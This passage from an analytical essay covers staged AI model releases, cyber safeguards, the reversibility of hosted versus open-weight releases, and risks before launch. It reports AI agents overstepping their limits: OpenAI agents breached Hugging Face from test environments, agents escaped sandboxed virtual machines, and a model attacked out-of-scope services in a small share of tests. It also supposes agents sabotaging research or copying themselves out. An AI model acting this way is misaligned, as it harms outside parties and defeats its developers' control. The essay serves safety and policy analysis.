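The preview's clearest benefit was extra time for the people paid to attack the model. The four private firms started on June 3, so they would have had 23 days before a full launch on June 26. The preview extended this to 36 days. OpenAI's *GPT-5.6 Preview System Card* (2026) has no separate sections on the four firms or on UK AISI's attacks, but the July version describes both.

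The July card also says that Sol's cyber safeguards block about ten times as much potentially harmful activity as previous models' safeguards did. OpenAI may have tightened them during the preview, or it may only have described them for the first time. The monitoring system's score on the difficult cybersecurity cases hardly changed: it was 81.6% in June and 80.6% in July. In its account of the filters and the red-teaming, OpenAI does not attribute any change to feedback from preview customers, so outsiders can't tell how much the company learned from them.

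OpenAI also divided the release of GPT-6 Astra by function. It gave the model to a limited set of organisations on September 3 and promised it to paying users and developers within days, according to Axios' *"Welcome to the AGI era," OpenAI says as GPT-6 Astra debuts* (2026). The most advanced cyber features remained limited to a small group of testers. Ordinary users could use Astra to review code for security flaws but not to write exploits, according to Android Central's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Astra with hacking risks in check*.

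Dividing a release by function has little effect on most users, since few need exploits. But it depends on filters that can distinguish defence from attack, and both often begin with the same request. OpenAI warned that Astra's safeguards might mistake legitimate work for misuse, according to Axios' *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The next stage began nine weeks later, on November 5, when OpenAI released GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra for authorised security work. Selected customers of Daybreak Red, OpenAI's programme for advanced security testing, received it first, and OpenAI planned to give it to the rest within weeks. On the same day, OpenAI opened the older GPT-5.6 Cyber to all Daybreak Red customers, according to The Indian Express' *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with ‘Critical’ cybersecurity rating*. OpenAI thus widens access to each model as it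 releases a stronger one to a small group.

Most of the results OpenAI published with GPT-6 Cyber came from its own staff. They used the model to find 81 previously unknown Firefox flaws that Mozilla, the browser's developer, rated high-severity. Mozilla has released fixes for many of them, according to Help Net Security's *OpenAI’s GPT-6 Cyber found 81 Firefox flaws earlier AI testing missed* (2026). Besides limiting harm, the restricted stage let defenders repair the software first.

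OpenAI also tested whether the model would attack a service outside its assignment. It refrained in 99.93% of tests without the safety instructions that OpenAI uses in deployment, and in all tests with them. The instructions matter because a 0.07% failure rate means seven attacks in every 10,000 opportunities.

Keeping capable models from most defenders has a drawback. Some security researchers say the limits on OpenAI's tier for defenders put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open models with the safeguards removed. This complaint is third-hand, from The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, which cites TechCrunch. It is most persuasive where open models are nearly as good as the restricted one, because where they are far behind, restricting access denies attackers something they can't get elsewhere.

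### Decisions that can be reversed

Developers also release models on the understanding that they can correct mistakes later. Righetti makes this a condition of his proposal for trials every six months. Writing for METR, he argues that a few months of raised risk may be tolerable if misuse is unlikely and the next trial is not too far away.

The difference between a hosted model and published weights is largely one of time. Weights are the numbers that make up a trained model. A company that hosts a model keeps the weights on its own servers and can change the filters or switch the model off. Once it publishes the weights, anyone can copy them, and people can remove the safeguards from their copies. The expected number of serious attacks is roughly

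c × a × t

where c is the chance that the model is dangerous, a is the number of attacks per year it would make possible if so, and t is the number of years for which people can misuse it.

Suppose c is 20% and a is one attack a year. If the developer of a hosted model finds and fixes the problem after eight months, the expected number of attacks is 0.13. If people use published weights for five years, the expected number is 1. A developer that publishes weights would need evidence that lowers c to under 3% to keep the risk as low as the hosted model's. These numbers are invented, and better defences might make the weights harmless in less than five years. But a would probably be higher for published weights, because no one monitors their use.

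A developer that intends to publish its model's weights can host the model first, finish the slow studies, and then publish. This delays publication by a few months. The delay offers less protection if a rival has already published the weights of an equally capable model.

For hosted models, noticing a problem usually takes longer than fixing it. OpenAI needed about a day to restore the previous version of GPT-4o, and Anthropic aims to strengthen its filters against a new jailbreak within days to weeks. But no one noticed for eleven months that Anthropic's filters were missing from the contractors' platforms. To find failures sooner, Anthropic checks conversations afterward and has specialist firms watch public forums and black markets for jailbreaks. The later checks can use more computing power than the live filters, so they catch more, but they come too late to stop the conversation.

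Switching a model off can be quick, but it can also cut off users who were not the target. In June 2026 the US government ordered Anthropic to suspend foreign nationals' access to its frontier models. Anthropic disabled Mythos 5 and Fable 5 for all users, according to TechCentral. Two weeks later the government let some trusted American organisations use Mythos 5 again. Developers that can exclude one group of users without shutting out the rest can act sooner and with less disruption.

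None of these measures can undo harm. An attacker who has obtained instructions for a weapon still has them after the developer repairs the filter, and a company can't make stolen data secret again. If a single attack could kill thousands of people, a developer can't use the first months of release to find out whether the model is safe.

Hosting also doesn't make a release fully reversible. As METR points out, taking a model offline ends misuse by customers, but the weights still exist and someone could steal them. The thief could then run the model without filters, and the company couldn't intervene, much as if it had published the weights.

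Anthropic's ASL-3 security measures include limits on how fast data can leave the systems that hold the model weights, which give staff time to notice and stop a transfer. If the weights total one terabyte, copying them out takes 28 hours at ten megabytes per second and almost twelve days at one megabyte per second. Anthropic described the limits as preliminary in 2025 and hoped to lower them over time.

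### Danger before release

All three ways of deciding early treat the public launch as the start of the danger. METR objects that this suits powerful AI less well than it suits products like cars, which mainly endanger their users. Before a model's release, someone could steal its weights, employees could secretly misuse it, or an AI agent with unintended goals could sabotage research or copy itself onto computers outside the company. Tests shortly before release come too late to prevent any of this if the company already uses the model.

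A longer wait can even increase these risks. Suppose a model breaks out of its permitted limits once in every 100,000 hours of work, and the company runs 1,000 copies around the clock during a four-week review. The copies would work 672,000 hours, so the company should expect about seven incidents before any customer has used the model. METR still considers testing before release necessary, because it can prevent misuse by outsiders. But waiting makes everyone safer only if the company restricts its own use of the model in the meantime.

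The breach of Hugging Face in July 2026 showed that testing can be dangerous. OpenAI's agents broke into the platform from the company's test environments while pursuing an assigned task, as Riley reports in *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber*. The models involved included GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased model that OpenAI has since deactivated, according to Fortune (2026). OpenAI learned of the breach a week later. Delaying the unreleased model's launch would not have prevented this harm, because it happened during testing.

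Testing a model for dangerous abilities carries particular risks because evaluators often switch off its safeguards and give it powerful tools. After the breach, OpenAI paused the training of new models for two weeks, monitored its agents more closely and isolated its test environments better.

The breach is a better argument for assessing models earlier and containing them before the riskiest tests than for testing less. METR recommends testing for dangerous capabilities at least before a company uses a model widely, better forecasting of what future models will be able to do, and not developing models that a company's safeguards cannot handle. Evaluators could open access in stages inside the company too, starting with written questions and simple tools in a sealed environment and allowing long runs with network access only after those results are in.

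The sealed environment needs testing as well. Help Net Security reports that in controlled tests, agents using GPT-6 Cyber and other OpenAI models combined several software flaws to escape from isolated virtual environments and run code on the host computers. OpenAI used the findings to patch software and tighten network restrictions. An environment that contained last year's models may therefore fail to contain the next one. Developers can do much of this testing before the new model exists by having their best current models try to break out of the environment planned for it.
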